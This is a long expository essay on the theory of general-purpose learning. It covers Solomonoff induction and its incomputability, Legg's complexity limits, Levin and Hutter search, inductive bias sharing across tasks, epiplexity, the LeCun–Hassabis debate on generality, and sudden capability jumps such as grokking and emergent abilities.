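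Sterkenburg shows with a variant of Putnam's recipe that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a computer could approximate a reliable predictor's probabilities from below, with estimates that never get worse. A program could then write 1s until an estimate shows that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, write a 0, and repeat. Each run of 1s must end, because a reliable predictor would eventually give the next 1 a probability above 1/2 if the 1s continued. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which contradicts its reliability.

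Anyone using the predictor has to stop the computation at some point and act on the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, a machine cannot follow the procedure.

### Computable predictors with narrower guarantees

Putnam's argument does not rule out computable predictors that compete with a very large class of other predictors. Leshem constructs one for the primitive-recursive predictors, which are roughly those whose programs fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. All such programs finish, and a computer can list them. Leshem's mixture adds predictor number e at round e(e + 1)/2, so it only has to run a finite number at a time.

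Leshem scores predictors by their expected number of mistakes instead of log loss. For N predictions, the mixture's regret against rival number 10 is at most about

55 + 5.31 × √N

This comes to about 5,400 extra mistakes in a million predictions (0.5%), but about 220 in a thousand (22%). The square root is unavoidable. On fair coin tosses, every predictor is wrong half the time on average, but the better in hindsight of "always 0" and "always 1" typically makes fewer mistakes than that, by an amount proportional to √N.

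Putnam's argument shows that the mixture cannot itself be primitive recursive. Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive predictor is wrong about half the time in the long run, while a version of the mixture has an error rate that falls towards zero. This is weaker evidence for general methods than it sounds, because that version's list of competing predictors includes lookup tables containing longer and longer stretches of the sequence itself. The regret bound is more relevant because it covers predictors with running times far beyond anything practical, so incomputability alone does not rule out a single method that competes with every practical one. The obstacle is how much data and computing the method would need.

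The one-algorithm argument also assumes that the general method is simple. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given Kolmogorov complexity must have about that complexity itself. A predictor that could learn every sequence a one-megabyte program can print would need about a megabyte of code. This is because Putnam's recipe adds only a few instructions to any predictor's own program to generate a sequence that the predictor fails on, so that sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

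Legg's theorem is not strong evidence against a simple universal learner, because the difficult sequences are extraordinarily slow to compute and people are unlikely to meet them. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. At the hundredth digit, that limit is about 40,000 years of work for a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. After n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that matches the data. This is too slow to be practical, since a prediction after only 50 digits could take about 5 × 10^30 steps.

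Legg also proves that we cannot identify the most powerful predictors mathematically. Above some level of complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of machine and axioms, no proof can show that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it described. That program would itself be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the earlier theorem that such predictors have no short description. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

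### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter is c bits long, switching machines adds at most c bits to any program. This limit stays fixed as the data grow, so the effect on average regret approaches zero.

The choice of universal machine can matter a great deal when data is finite. Someone could design a universal machine that prints a chosen gigabyte of data in response to a one-bit command and runs every other program normally. That gigabyte would count as extremely simple on that machine. If translating between two machines takes a 100,000-bit interpreter, their predictors could differ by an average of 0.1 bits per prediction over a million predictions, and by much more over a thousand. Sterkenburg adds that for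 any two Solomonoff–Levin predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. All such predictors converge on sequences generated by a computable process, so long-run disagreement is limited to sequences that no computable process generates.

People usually defend Solomonoff induction by saying that it formalises Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. But if almost any explanation counts as simple on some machine, they also need a reason to prefer one machine to another.

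### Simplicity relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to everything the learner already has access to, which they call its information vantage point. They give the universal computer a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the internet, and let programs look things up in it. Someone with an internet connection can obtain the full text of *Hamlet* with a command of fewer than thirty characters, so the play is simple from that vantage point. A short command can likewise fetch a better programming language if one is available, so the choice of the underlying machine matters much less.

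They then prove a sharper bound than the one based on program length. The universal predictor's regret against a rival is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a small constant. They measure this information as the number of bits by which the universal predictor's loss on the data would fall if it could also consult the rival's code. A rival therefore gains no advantage from the size of its program if the program has nothing to do with the data.

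For example, the specialist whose code contains a block of 1,000 coin tosses has about 1,000 bits of information about the data, so it can beat the universal predictor by about 1,000 bits. If the block is also posted online, the universal predictor can look it up, and the specialist's possible advantage shrinks to roughly the length of the block's address.

No one can generate such information from nothing, either. If an engineer designs a rival using the information already available, random numbers and 200 bits of new instructions, the rival's code will contain, on average, at most about 200 bits of extra information about the data. Applying this limit to human engineers requires assuming that their thinking is a computable process. Under that assumption, Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that no realistic alternative can be much better than the ideal predictor. This doesn't establish that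 the ideal predictor itself will do well.

The theorem covers only log loss. If a predictor must instead guess each digit and is scored by its number of mistakes, there is a sequence on which the ideal predictor is wrong every time. At least one of the predictors "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence, although neither contains any information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues think such a sequence is unlikely to occur naturally and leave a more general bound to future work.

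The guarantee also depends on how a learner treats past experience. If it starts afresh on each of a hundred tasks but can look up earlier ones, the bound applies to each task separately, and the limit on total regret is a hundred times as large. If it treats the tasks as one long sequence, the limit is lower, but the learner can be slower to adapt. For example, after a very long run of 0s, it gives a 1 almost no probability, while a learner that starts afresh gives it much more. A universal learner that moves between domains would have to balance lower total regret against faster adaptation.

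### Whether the ideal gives any guidance

Sterkenburg doubts that people who build real learners can learn much from the ideal predictor, which its advocates call a gold standard that practical methods can approximate. Its distinctive merit is universal reliability, and by Putnam's argument every computable approximation loses that completely. More computation gives a closer approximation in a formal sense, but this does not establish which of two approximations will predict better on the data available now.

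He also argues that almost any method counts as an approximation of the ideal predictor. For any computable method, even one that always predicts 0, someone can choose a universal machine and a limit on running time that make the cut-off version of the ideal identical to that method. A good argument for one machine over the others would narrow the choice, but in his view it would amount to an argument for a particular inductive bias. The ideal predictor is reliable because it gives every candidate some weight, and he is unsure what its preference for short programs adds. He thinks researchers would do better to study the bias their method actually has.

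The two 2026 papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that no computable method is universal, that every learner needs a bias from outside its data, and that simplicity means little until someone specifies what it is relative to. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Sterkenburg on this last point and respond by defining simplicity relative to the vantage point. This is a good way to choose which machine to use, because it ties the choice to what a learner can look up. However, it does not answer Sterkenburg's objection about approximations. Their theorem allows the ideal predictor unlimited computing time, so the theorem cannot rank two methods that must run with the same limited amount of computing. They recommend aiming for their bound mainly when a general system has far more computing power than the specialist it competes with.

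Some computable methods keep useful guarantees, so Sterkenburg's objection is too strong if it means that none do. Leshem's mixture has a guarantee against a huge class of rivals. The forum post *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* derives a weaker bound of the same kind for a version of Solomonoff induction with limited computing. That bound still depends only partly on the choice of machine. However, these results concern particular methods, and proving them required more than the advice to approximate the ideal.

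The one-algorithm argument depends on the gap between current methods and the best prediction that the available information allows. If the gap is small, a new general method could gain little without new data. Ebtekar and colleagues describe how the ideal predictor could in principle reveal the gap. For example, some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether the background contains water. If the ideal predictor avoided this mistake after seeing the same training pictures, a better algorithm could avoid it too; otherwise, the classifier would need more information. Nobody can run this test exactly, because the ideal predictor is uncomputable.

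## What generality costs when data and computing are limited

The ideal predictor has unlimited computing time, and it may need an enormous amount of data before its guarantee is useful. A learner on a real machine has limited data and computing time. Making it more general usually takes more of one or both, although related tasks can share the extra data and computation.

### Choosing from a pool of specialists

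An easy way to build a general learner is to collect existing specialised methods. The learner keeps the method with the lowest error on validation examples, which are data held back from training, as in cross-validation. Nobody has to redesign this procedure for a new domain, provided the collection contains a method that suits that domain.

Luck affects the measured errors, so the learner may not keep the best method. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent measurements, limits how much luck can matter. For one method and n validation examples, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For K methods, the probability that at least one measurement is off by more than ε is at most K times that. Setting this limit to 5% and solving for ε gives

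ε = √(ln(40K) ÷ 2n)

With 100 methods and 10,000 validation examples, ε is about 0.02, so with 95% confidence every measured error is within about 2 percentage points of the method's true error. If the best method has a true error of 10%, its measured error is at most 12%. The chosen method's measured error is no higher than that, so its true error is at most 14%. In general, the chosen method's true error is within about 4 points of the best method's.

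Choosing from a larger pool of methods takes little extra data. With a million methods and the same 10,000 examples, the chosen method is still within about 6 points of the best. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a validation set can in some ways make any class of models effectively small, because the guarantee depends on the number of finished candidates rather than their complexity. The guarantee is useless if there are too few examples. With 100 methods and only 100 validation examples, the limit on the gap is about 41 points. The validation examples must also be a random sample of the cases the method will be used on later.

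As the pool of methods grows, the computing needed increases much faster than the data needed, since a pool of 100 methods needs 100 training runs. That many runs is trivial for small models but prohibitive for the largest ones.

If developers can use validation data to choose the best existing method for each domain, a new universal learner has to beat that combination of methods, which is harder than beating any one of them. Suppose one method gets 5% of medical images and 30% of legal documents wrong, and another gets 25% and 8% wrong. A new learner that gets 10% wrong in both domains has a lower average error than either. But with enough validation examples, developers could pick the better method for each domain and get only 5% and 8% wrong.

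A new learner has a lower standard to meet where the pool contains no suitable method, as might be true for the unfamiliar robot in Byrnes's forecast. If the learner is better only in some domains, people can add it to the pool and use it in those domains. The gain in each is the new learner's lead over the best earlier method, minus the small loss from having to select a method.

### Searching through every program

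A pool contains only methods that someone has already thought of. In 1973 Levin described a search that covers every possible program, which Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The search applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, where a computer can check the proposed factors by multiplying them together. It runs all programs in parallel, giving a program of k bits a fraction 2^−k of the computing time, and stops when one produces an answer that passes the check.

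If a k-bit program can solve a problem and check the answer in t steps, Levin's search solves it in at most about 2^k × t steps, without anyone having to know which program that is. The slowdown factor of 2^k stays the same however large the numbers to factor become, so theorists call the search optimal up to a constant factor.

The difficulty is the size of the constant. For a 20-bit program, it is about a million, so one second of work becomes 12 days. For a 100-bit program, which is about as long as a twelve-letter word, it is about 10^30, so one second becomes 4 × 10^22 years. Useful programs are usually much longer than 100 bits.

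A programmer can shorten the search by choosing a language in which useful programs are short. If a library of ready-made routines cuts a program from 100 bits to 20, the search becomes 2^80 times faster. Hutter reports that researchers have, with care, successfully applied Levin search to some fairly hard learning problems. But the choice of language is an inductive bias, and the programmer needs some way to find a good one. Learning adds another difficulty, because a computer can check whether a rule fits the training data but not whether it will fit unseen cases.

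Hutter's own algorithm removes the multiplying factor. The user supplies a formal definition of a problem, for instance a slow program that solves it. The algorithm then does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time listing all possible proofs, looking for ones which show that some other program gives the same answers within a stated time limit.
- It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
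- It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. Each run is twice as long as the one before, so that it wastes little time on a slow program before a faster one turns up.

If some provably correct program has a time limit of t steps, the doubling runs take at most 4t steps. These runs get only 80% of the computing time, so the total is at most 5t steps, plus the time needed to find the program and calculate its time limit. For large enough inputs, the algorithm is usually only about five times slower than the best program that anyone could prove correct. For example, it would automatically use a faster method of matrix multiplication even if no mathematician had discovered it.

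Finding the program takes a fixed number of steps, but that number doubles with every extra bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, Hutter's formula gives more than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls such constants "tremendous", but suggests that better theorem provers could reduce them and notes that the search for proofs need not start again for each new input. His theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which include most learning problems. For instance, people use examples to teach a machine to recognise faces because they cannot write down a definition.

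Both algorithms are short and general, so simplicity and generality are not hard to achieve on their own. The one-algorithm argument depends on a method that is also fast on problems of practical size. Levin's and Hutter's results cover two particular searches, so they do not prove that every general method must be as slow.

### Whether a simple learner can acquire complexity from data

Legg's theorem that very powerful predictors must be complex seems to conflict with the idea of a simple master algorithm. Supporters of the idea can reply that the algorithm would start simple and become complex by learning.

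The reply is partly right. Legg's predictors take the whole sequence so far as an input, so the theorem limits the size of the program before it sees any data, but not how much the program can learn. In the earlier example of a repeating block of coin tosses, a short program that looks for repeats could learn a block of any length. After learning a block of a million tosses, it would be using a million bits of information, almost none of which was in its code.

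However, Legg proves that there are sequences that no short predictor can learn to predict, no matter how much of the sequence it is given. Predicting them requires information that has to be in the predictor from the start. He also shows that the theorem holds when complexity includes computing time. For any predictor that takes one second per digit, there is a sequence that takes only slightly longer per digit to generate, and the predictor gets every digit of it wrong.

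People are unlikely to meet such sequences, so the theorem doesn't rule out a simple algorithm that learns most of what they need. The repeating block shows a more practical drawback of generality, because a learner that starts without a specialist's million bits of knowledge has to see a million digits to get them.

### How related tasks share the cost

A general learner can spread the extra data it needs over many tasks if the tasks have something in common. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, calculates how much data this saves. In his model, a learner meets a series of tasks from one environment, such as recognising different people's faces. It uses several examples of each task to choose a set of candidate solutions for the whole environment. The choice is good if the set also contains accurate solutions to new tasks from that environment.

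Baxter applies this to a neural network with two parts. One part turns an image into k features, perhaps the distance between the eyes or the shape of the jaw, and all tasks share its W adjustable numbers. The other part is a small set of about k numbers for each task, which combines the features into an answer. If the learner trains on n tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each task grows in proportion to

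k + W ÷ n

Suppose there are 50 features and 100,000 shared parameters. Ignoring constant factors and the required accuracy, one task alone needs about 100,050 examples. Ten tasks need about 10,050 each, and a thousand need about 150 each. The thousand tasks together use about 150,000 examples, whereas learning each one separately would take about 100 million. Once the learner has good features, a new task needs about 50 examples.

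The saving disappears if each task needs its own features, because there is then no shared data requirement to divide by n, and a thousand tasks need a thousand times as much data as one. Baxter's general bound covers the whole range from shared to separate features. The number of examples it requires per task never rises as tasks are added, but it may not fall either. This assumes the learner can choose from sets of patterns rich enough for all the tasks. If it has to represent unrelated tasks with too few features, it will do worse on some of them. Later comparisons of general and specialised systems measure how often this happens.

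Baxter's guarantee for new tasks is much more demanding. It requires a number of training tasks roughly proportional to W, which would be 100,000 in the example. Experience suggests this is far too pessimistic. In an experiment Baxter cites, a network with several hundred thousand adjustable numbers learned features from 400 Japanese characters, and these features were good enough to classify about 2,600 new characters.

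The guarantee also holds only on average across tasks in the environment. If the best available patterns have an average error of 2%, up to a tenth of new tasks could still have errors of 20% or more. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks from a different environment. For example, features that suit Japanese characters may be useless for diagnosing illness.

The learner also still needs a bias of its own, the collection of sets it may choose from, which Baxter calls a "hyper-bias". He argues that a hyper-bias is often much easier to supply than the right features, since a designer need only assume that good features exist and that some neural network can compute them. This is a fairly strong argument for general methods, because although the no-free-lunch theorems require some starting bias, a loose one may be enough if there are many related tasks.

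### What a learner with limited computing can find

Baxter counts examples and ignores computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure a learner can extract from data when its computing is limited. They consider every program that assigns probabilities to the data within a fixed time limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + expected log loss on the data

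The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures structure. The remaining loss measures what looks random to a learner with that time limit.

Suppose a dataset has a million bits. A 100-bit program predicts it no better than coin tosses, for a total of 1,000,100 bits. A 50,000-bit program cuts the loss to 800,000 bits, for a total of 850,000. A 300,000-bit program cuts the loss to 600,000 bits, for a total of 900,000. If these are the only options, the second program has the smallest total, so the epiplexity is its length, 50,000 bits.

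Epiplexity can differ greatly from Kolmogorov complexity, which allows a program unlimited time. A good random-number generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity. But a learner that doesn't know the generator's secret starting number cannot feasibly find the pattern, so almost all of the output looks random and the epiplexity is close to zero.

A learner with little computing may also need a longer program than the one that produced the data. In the Game of Life, a few simple rules decide which squares on a grid turn on or off at each step. A learner with enough time can apply the rules repeatedly to predict the grid many steps ahead. One with less time has to learn shortcuts, such as which moving shapes tend to appear and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues found this in a similar but simpler system. Networks that predicted its distant future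 without working through the steps in between learned more structure as their computing increased. But above a certain amount of computing, a network that worked through the steps one at a time did better with a much shorter program.

They do not expect such a simple solution to become practical for most natural data. Even if the laws of physics are short, nobody can predict a conversation by simulating every atom. A practical predictor of conversations therefore has to contain a lot of detail, though the algorithm that learns this detail could still be short.

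In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some digits of a starting pattern and trained a language model to predict what the pattern turned into after four steps of a simple rule. The computing needed to reach the best possible score grew exponentially with the number of hidden digits, which is consistent with checking every combination. Even with a short rule and plenty of data, working backwards to the missing digits could take a lot of computing.

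Computing can also partly replace data. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training program are short, so the trained network contains little information by Kolmogorov's measure, but it contains megabytes of useful knowledge for anyone who cannot repeat the thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. The previous section's theorem that nobody can create information from nothing assumes unlimited computing time. When computing time is limited, a new method could gain a lot by using it better, even without new data.

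How broadly a system learns also depends on its training data. Finzi and colleagues estimated that, with equal computing, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and chess games had more than small images. More than 99% of the information in the images looked random, mostly because exact pixel values are unpredictable. This may help explain why training on text tends to carry over to more tasks than training on images.

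The order of the data mattered too. Some of their models saw the final position of each chess game before its moves, and others saw the moves first. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the models that did this learned more structure. They later did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. So better data, or the same data in a better order, can make a system more general without a new learning algorithm. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures structure whether or not it is useful, so a high value does not guarantee good results on a particular new task.

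### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have argued publicly about these trade-offs. In late 2025 LeCun, then at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people only seem general to themselves, and that they are bad at chess because they cannot remember and explore enough positions. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he held that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are mathematical models of general-purpose computers, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

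LeCun and three co-authors then set out the opposing case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They answer that even if brains do approximate Turing machines, limited time and memory let brains handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. Their main example is AlphaFold, a system designed to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a machine built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match the best specialist at either.

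The no-free-lunch theorem gives little support to the case for specialists, because it averages over all possible problems, while the aim is for AI to learn only useful ones. The energy argument works for tasks that have nothing in common. But in the example based on Baxter's formula, a thousand related tasks together needed only about one and a half times as much data as one task alone. Whether a fixed budget favours specialists therefore depends on how much the tasks share, which the theorems don't determine.

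A simpler argument for specialists is that, on any one task and with a fixed amount of data and computing, the best possible method cannot be worse than a general one, because the general method is one of the options. But the best method for predicting how proteins fold might involve training on other subjects, and finding it may take years of expert work. The argument also doesn't establish how large the specialist's advantage would be.

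Hassabis's claim about Turing machines holds for running programs but not for learning tasks from observations. With enough memory, a general-purpose computer can carry out any computable task once someone supplies the right program. But by Putnam's argument, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Where learning is possible in principle, it may still be impractically slow, as Levin's search is. Hassabis's better evidence is that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess and build airliners. This suggests that a bias can be useful far outside the conditions that produced it, although it is an observation about people and doesn't follow from any theorem.

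The two sides disagree less about learning algorithms than they appear to. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that make good use of more computing tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. They expect designers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they expect the systems to still benefit from concentrating on proteins. The same learning algorithm could then train one system for proteins and another for laundry without anyone redesigning it, and it would count as a universal learner even though each system was narrow.

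Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea of a single best architecture, partly because finding one would suggest that AI had stopped evolving. This concern may be a reason to keep exploring alternatives, but it isn't evidence that no such architecture exists.

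## Sudden improvement in learning theory and in small experiments

As a learner's data, computing or size grows steadily, it can do badly for a long time and then quickly start to do well, even if nobody changes its design. In an exact example from statistical physics, a very simple learner jumps from poor predictions to perfect ones at a critical amount of data. The best practical algorithm for this problem needs more data than the problem strictly requires, so a better algorithm could also produce a jump.

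### A jump to perfect prediction

A perceptron is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive and "no" otherwise. In the binary version, every weight is either +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and another binary perceptron, the "student", is trained to recover those weights from the labelled examples. With n weights, there are 2^n possible teachers. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so the student needs at least n examples.

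In 1990 the physicist Géza Györgyi used a non-rigorous method to predict that the best possible student improves gradually up to about 1.249 examples per weight, and then jumps to perfect prediction. With 10,000 weights, that is about 12,490 examples. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved Györgyi's result for very large numbers of weights in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition, and the freezing of water is another example.

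A rough count explains the jump. Suppose each student has 1,000 weights. A student with one wrong weight misclassifies about 2% of random inputs, and there are only 1,000 such students, so after 500 examples every one of them has probably been ruled out by a mistake. A student with 150 wrong weights misclassifies about 25% of inputs, but there are about 10^182 such students, so it takes about 1,440 examples to bring the expected number that have made no mistakes below one.

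The examples therefore rule out the nearly right students first, and some badly wrong ones last much longer. Once those are ruled out too, only the teacher's own weights fit the data, so the student is never slightly wrong. Counting this way gives a threshold of about 1.45 examples per weight. The true threshold is lower because a few unusually uninformative sets of examples raise the average number of students that still fit the data.

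A student with continuously adjustable weights can have an arbitrarily small error. According to *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), the error of such students eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, provided the training error varies smoothly with the weights. Barbier and colleagues also found no jump for one kind of perceptron with continuous weights. But continuous weights don't guarantee gradual improvement. Schwarze and Hertz calculated in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (1993) that networks in which many perceptrons vote on the answer improve suddenly, whether their weights are binary or continuous.

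### What the data allow and what an algorithm can find

A perceptron with 1,000 binary weights has 2^1000 possible settings, too many for any computer to check. The best practical method known, generalised approximate message passing, repeatedly revises an estimate of every weight. Barbier and colleagues show that it predicts as well as any method could, except when there are between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight. In that range, the data determine the weights but the algorithm doesn't find them. They suspect that no efficient algorithm can, though nobody has proved this.

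The gap is wider for some other rules. In one, the teacher answers "yes" when the total is far from zero in either direction, with the cut-off chosen so that both answers are equally common. One example per weight is enough in principle. Message passing does no better than guessing with up to 1.36 examples per weight, and needs 1.566 for perfect prediction. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with far more examples. Message passing does much better because it is a specialised method that is given the form of the rule in advance.

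Theorists call this difference a statistical-to-computational gap. It is the difference between what the best possible procedure could learn from the data and what the best known algorithm can learn in a feasible time. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard example, which we can picture as a social network. Suppose the network has a million people, each pair are friends with probability 1/2, and someone secretly picks a group and makes all its members friends with each other. An exhaustive search could find the group if it had just over 40 people, but known fast algorithms can find it only if it has around 1,000.

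Zadik and colleagues closed a different gap. In their problem, each data point is a list of d numbers. Along one hidden direction its value is always +1 or −1, and in every other direction it is random. The best earlier fast algorithm needed more than about d² data points to find the hidden direction, and proofs about several broad classes of algorithm suggested that this was the limit. Zadik and colleagues instead used a 1982 algorithm for finding short vectors in a regular grid, and needed only d + 1 data points. For d = 1,000, this cuts the data needed from about a million points to 1,001.

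So one algorithmic idea can bring an enormous gain at once. But this method fails if the data contain even a little noise, and no fast algorithm can solve the noisy version of a closely related problem if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Most real data are noisy, so a general learner could seldom use this method.

Other gaps may be permanent. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) discusses perceptrons that have to fit random labels. Almost all the solutions are isolated, so an algorithm gets no sign that it is close to one. Known algorithms succeed only where they can find rare clusters of neighbouring solutions. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) leaves open whether further work could close the gap for this problem. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026)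 has since ruled out one class of algorithm for finding the isolated solutions.

### Grokking

Grokking is a delay between memorising and generalising, in which a network fits its training examples but does little better than chance on new ones until much later in training. Alethea Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022. The usual test is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out that the table of answers is finite, so researchers can check every case left out of training.

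*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay to the size of the network's weights. Memorising the table takes much larger weights than representing the rule, and the training procedure steadily pushes the weights to shrink. The network memorises first, and its weights then shrink until the general solution takes over. All 20 training runs on modular multiplication showed the delay. On a parity task, where memorising did not take larger weights, the networks became accurate on the training examples and on new ones at the same time. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), however, describes the causal link between weight size and the delay as unclear.

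A better inductive bias can remove the delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports experiments that restricted a network to match two features of modular addition: the order of the numbers doesn't matter, and the numbers wrap round. The restrictions greatly shortened the delay and sometimes eliminated it. At least on this task, the improvement was sudden partly because the network was flexible and its bias was poorly suited to the problem.

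### Parity and hidden progress

A parity function depends on whether the number of 1s among certain digits is odd or even. Suppose an input has 50 random digits and its label depends on the parity of three of them. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and 20 examples are almost always enough to rule out all the wrong ones. Finding the right set is still difficult because a guess that includes only two of the right digits matches the label half the time, no better than a guess that includes none.

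Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on problems like this. In almost all of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. Barak and colleagues conclude that training gradually strengthens the connections to the relevant digits while the error barely changes. If training instead tried combinations at random until it found the right one, it would sometimes succeed very early, but this never happened in a million runs. The timing also depended mainly on the network's starting weights, and much less on which examples it was trained on. For one idealised network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for almost all of the time before the network solves the problem.

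The one-algorithm argument assumes that incomplete versions of the general method are weak. Parity is a useful comparison because a solution to it can be two-thirds right and still perform no better than chance. However, anyone who measured the connections inside the network would have seen the improvement coming.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this kind of early warning on 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting point. Each model suddenly learned to continue repeated patterns, after first developing a component that uses information from the preceding word. The time when this component formed was an almost perfect predictor of the order in which the models gained the ability, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of training. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, it also formed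 in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. A more complete set of signs gave no false alarms. Such forecasts require researchers to know how an ability works, which they would not know for an undiscovered method.

### Emergent abilities in language models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that large language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the examples of emergent abilities.

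Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. As its accuracy on each part improves steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score jumps from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models differed in size and in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in performance,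 even though the probability of success had risen gradually.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so the scoring method had not created them. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where highly successful models first appeared, but most models succeeded only at considerably larger sizes. The size at which a typical model jumps can therefore be well above the minimum size an ability needs.

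In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training, using language models of five sizes with ten random seeds for each. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all those of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, though earlier on average in larger models.

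The jump came when a model learned which earlier words to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues took the version of a model saved just before the jump and gave it the attention patterns from the version saved just after. This recovered most of the improvement. In an artificial task, biasing the model towards the correct pattern from the start made learning smooth and almost immediate. On the same task, a different architecture learned the pattern about ten times better than a transformer. A change of design could therefore remove a bottleneck like this, although the largest language model in the study had 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

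### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

If a system learns many things suddenly but at different times, its overall progress can still look smooth. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks, some much more common in the data than others. The network learned each task abruptly, generally starting with the common ones. The fall in its average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the fall for a typical task.

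*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) treats learning in general this way, as acquiring many separate skills. If the kth most common skill accounts for a share of the error proportional to 1/k², then 5.8% of the original error remains after a model has learned ten skills, and 3.0% after 20. The eleventh skill removes only half a percentage point, so its effect is hard to see on the overall curve.

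*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a task is a sum of separate components, a two-layer network can learn each one suddenly while its total error falls gradually. If the sizes of the components fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the network takes about ten times as long to learn the tenth component as the first, and its total squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1 divided by training time.

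The total improves smoothly only if the jumps come at different times. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues used 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. Once the network had learned a task's own parity, it could answer half of that task's cases but could only guess the rest at even odds, so progress on the task paused until the network learned the shared parity. If a network learns a shared component last, it can improve on many tasks at once.

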